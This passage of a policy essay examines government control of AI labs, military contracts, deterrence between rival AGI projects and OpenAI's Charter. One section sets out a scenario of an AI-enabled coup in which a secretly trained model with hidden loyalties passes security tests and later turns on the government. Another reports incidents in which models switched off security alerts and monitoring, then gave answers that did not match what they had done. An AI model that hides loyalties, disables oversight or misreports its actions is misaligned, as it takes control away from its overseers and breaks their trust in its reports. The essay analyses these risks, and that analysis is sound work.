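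The security argument is the best part of his case, because it applies even to a lab that sells nothing to the army. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs, though outsiders can't easily check this claim. A lab that needs the intelligence agencies to guard its model would struggle to stay independent of them.

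Some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts have already come due.

| What he predicted in 2024 | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI would bring in over $100 billion a year by about 2026 | Roughly right. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had a combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion. |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems, would alarm Washington | Partly right. Anthropic's Mythos, which finds flaws in software, caused a stir among officials. |
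| By 2026 or 2027, officials would ask whether to start a Manhattan Project for AGI | An official commission on China had urged one in 2024, but the government has not announced one. |
| The leading labs would merge into a national effort | No merger. OpenAI's chief executive has discussed the idea with his staff. |
| The core researchers would move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign of it. |

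The record supports his prediction that the state would pay more attention, but the takeover itself is still an extrapolation.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* offers electricity as a different precedent. Every tank and missile depends on it, yet private companies developed and spread it, and governments mostly stayed customers. The same is true of steel and computing. But no power company ever had a generator that could win a war before its rivals built one. Electricity is the better comparison if AI's military value comes from spreading many systems through an army over decades, and the atomic bomb is better if the value lies in one lab's model that nobody else can match.

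A government also has less need to fund AGI than it had to fund the atomic bomb. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American output at their peak. That would be about $100 billion today, roughly one year of committed spending on Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners. Since private investors are already paying for the computers, the state could demand control over what the labs do without taking ownership of them.

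Others want the government to nationalise the labs. The journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and wants it taken away from "oligarchs". Nationalisation would remove the profit motive, but it would also give the labs to the government that demanded "all lawful uses". Adam Thierer replies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control.

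### How rivals might respond

Aschenbrenner expects rivals to try to sabotage or even attack the American project, and he wants the government to defend it so that it can win the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue instead that the threat of sabotage would give states little reason to seek a monopoly on superintelligence. Each state would know that if it came close to a monopoly, its rivals could sabotage its project, for example with cyberattacks. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and present it as a situation that may soon exist rather than as advice to attack anyone.

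The theory weakens the argument that a lab's military work makes the world safer. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International in a letter that AI could help democracies deter aggression and perhaps make future conflict less likely. A modest advantage could plausibly do that, but if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a decisive one gives a rival a reason to attack the lab's data centres. Refusing military customers wouldn't protect the lab, because a rival would know that the state could take over a civilian model later.

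*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such threats would slow AI down but not stop it for good. They could also lead to war. As projects became better protected against hackers and saboteurs, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, which is a very unstable basis for peace. Still, unlike a race, mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which would give a careful lab more time to test its models.

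According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path" for the result to be good. He is well placed to know how fast the models are improving, but he also has a commercial interest in selling them.

### Whether a better model gives a lab more say

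A lab with the best model might instead become powerful enough to dictate terms to the state. Whether it could depends on the state's alternatives. A government that dislikes a lab's limits can accept them, switch to another supplier or take control of the lab. Accepting costs the government whatever the forbidden uses are worth. Switching costs it the lab's lead over the next-best supplier. Taking control costs it a legal fight, delays and the engineers who leave. The lab therefore keeps its limits only if

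*value of the forbidden uses < the lab's lead over the next supplier*, and

*value of the forbidden uses < cost of taking control*.

Here are some invented figures for Tarn.

| Tarn's position | Cost of accepting its limits | Cost of switching | Cost of taking control | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several similar labs | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | Switches |
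| Well ahead of the others | $5 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | Accepts |
| Alone with a system that could decide a war | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | Takes control |

As Tarn pulls ahead, its bargaining power rises and then collapses. That power would last longer if Tarn forbade only a few things that the state didn't much want to do. In the last row, the state would accept Tarn's limits if they cost it $10 billion instead of $200 billion. Aschenbrenner would answer that officials still wouldn't leave such a system in private hands, because they would fear the lab itself as well as its terms.

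Mythos is the nearest thing to a real test of whether the answer changes. After Anthropic unveiled it, the White House reopened talks with the company, and Amodei visited in April 2026 to meet Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, as Valinsky reports. Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up", according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The Pentagon still signed agreements with Anthropic's rivals on 1 May and continued to exclude Anthropic. Government lawyers later defended that exclusion in court while, as Axios reports, officials were working out how to adopt Mythos.

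Both reactions make sense if the government looked at each product separately. Officials evidently thought Mythos offered something for hacking and cyberdefence that they couldn't easily get elsewhere, but they could switch suppliers for general military work. Some Pentagon staff thought Anthropic's tools were better and didn't want to give them up. However, newer suppliers said the military now took less than three months to clear them for its classified networks, instead of 18 months or more. That made it easier for the Pentagon to switch and made any one lab's lead less valuable.

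The White House's talks with Anthropic about Mythos are only weak evidence that a strong model can protect a lab's limits. Anthropic's two red lines don't prohibit finding and patching software flaws, so the White House could want Mythos for that work without accepting a limit it disliked. The talks show that a lab can get a meeting by building something the government needs, but not that the government will accept its terms.

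The same capability also led to more government control. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could get around the models' safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and "future models", according to The Indian Express. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Lutnick described the process as working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

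OpenAI also came under government influence, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. It limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after discussions with the government, and Altman said he disliked the idea of officials picking the customers. The state already has some say over who can use the most capable models, without owning a lab or declaring a Manhattan Project for AI.

Treating "the state" as a single actor is also a simplification, because a lab may gain influence over one department and none over another. In early September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion despite comments by Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned".

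### AI that is loyal to a few people

So far, the argument has assumed that the government or the lab acts as a body. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a worse possibility, in which a handful of people inside either one use AI to seize a country. Their mechanism works roughly like this:

1. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers and officials to help, and those people can refuse.
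2. AI becomes good enough to do their work, and the army and the civil service let it.
3. A small group makes sure that the AI obeys them and nobody else.
4. They order it to take over, and too few people remain in positions where refusing would stop them.

The third step could happen in three ways. A head of state or a general could openly replace staff with AI built to follow his orders. A lab's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, and it might pass the army's security tests, go into military robots and later turn against the government. Or a few executives or officials could keep a superhuman system to themselves and use its skill at strategy, weapons design, persuasion and hacking to build up power until they could take over.

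Military sales matter most for the second route, because they would put the lab's model inside the military's weapons. Michael had no good evidence of backdoors in Anthropic's models, but any army that buys AI from a private lab is right to worry about hidden loyalties.

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge of AGI partly because he fears a coup by a company's chief executive. He trusts the checks that have restrained governments for centuries, such as courts and "generals refusing to follow illegal orders". But a general's refusal matters much less if the president can command drones directly. Moving AGI from a company to the state would reduce the danger from company leaders but might increase the danger from government leaders.

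Davidson and his co-authors want labs to write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading labs more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The Pentagon has partly followed the last of these by signing several companies for its classified networks. That helps only if no single model controls a large part of the force. Two suppliers whose models check each other's orders would give more protection than many suppliers that each do a separate job.

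Rules against misuse are harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's recent conduct. An "all lawful uses" clause doesn't permit a coup, because a coup is illegal. But once models have replaced soldiers, illegal orders will still have to be refused, most obviously by the models themselves. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, though, building in this safeguard might give the government grounds to exclude the lab. Congress could solve the problem by requiring military AI to refuse such orders, which would also take the decision away from the labs.

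Audits may be difficult too. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two October incidents in which its models wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems. The models then gave answers that didn't match what they had done, and nobody had a good explanation. Auditors who can't explain an accident may struggle to find something a skilled engineer has deliberately hidden, though these incidents aren't evidence of secret loyalty.

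One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would be taking a huge risk, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. A system with aims of its own could then keep the power it had seized. That might deter a cautious plotter, but it makes a reckless one's attempt even more dangerous for everyone else.

No one has seen a coup like this. Armies are already automating parts of their work, but the full argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials almost completely. The argument deserves attention now mainly because a government that already had such a force would have little reason to accept new limits on it.

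### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project and help it, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. A lab that kept this promise would put its mission ahead of its profits about as clearly as any company could.

The trigger has a gap unrelated to the military. Suppose three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of reaching AGI within two years. None passes the 50% mark, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. OpenAI might therefore never have to act on its promise in a close race, even though the promise was meant to prevent a late race without time for safety.

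A military customer would add a different problem if OpenAI stopped competing. OpenAI could keep supplying the models it had already built without breaking its contract, but the Pentagon would still mind, because it wants each new model within weeks. A supplier that had stopped building new models would soon be of little use to an army. At a hearing in Anthropic's case, Judge Katsas remarked that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today".

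How strongly the Pentagon objected would depend on which project was ahead. If the safer project belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI would be giving its researchers and computing power to a company the Pentagon calls a supply-chain risk. The formal designation probably wouldn't forbid this, but a cautious board might not want to test that. If the project were foreign, the government could use export controls, as it did in June. Helping a Chinese project would be out of the question in practice, however safe it was. If the project were American and had the Pentagon's approval, the government would probably welcome the help, and OpenAI could cite its Charter as a reason to join the kind of merger Aschenbrenner predicted.

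The lab could therefore keep its promise while working for the military, but only for projects the government approves of. That is a much narrower promise than the original, which had no nationality requirement and was supposed to serve all of humanity.

Commercial pressure may have already weakened the Charter's commitment to step aside. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in August 2026, but the company's newer principles don't mention stepping aside, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals, here's what's changing* (2026) points out. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They have a point, since a single lab with no rivals would be dangerous, but a lab could use the same argument to justify never stepping aside.

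The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman described three possible endings for AI to his staff in October. The first is an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Hassabis, the big labs merge or work under one organisation that supplies its member states, according to Inc. Russia. In the third, one company gets so far ahead that it can shut off everyone else's computing. Huxiu reports that he favours the first and opposes the third, but told staff that OpenAI can't give up its competitive position while it waits for others to agree.

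The "Demis plan" resembles the Charter's promise, except that every lab would step aside at once. No lab would then have to fear being the only one to stop, although the member states would still have armies. Until such an agreement exists, OpenAI could show that its own promise still holds by naming who decides when the trigger is met, and by writing into its Pentagon contract a right to stop supplying new models at that point.
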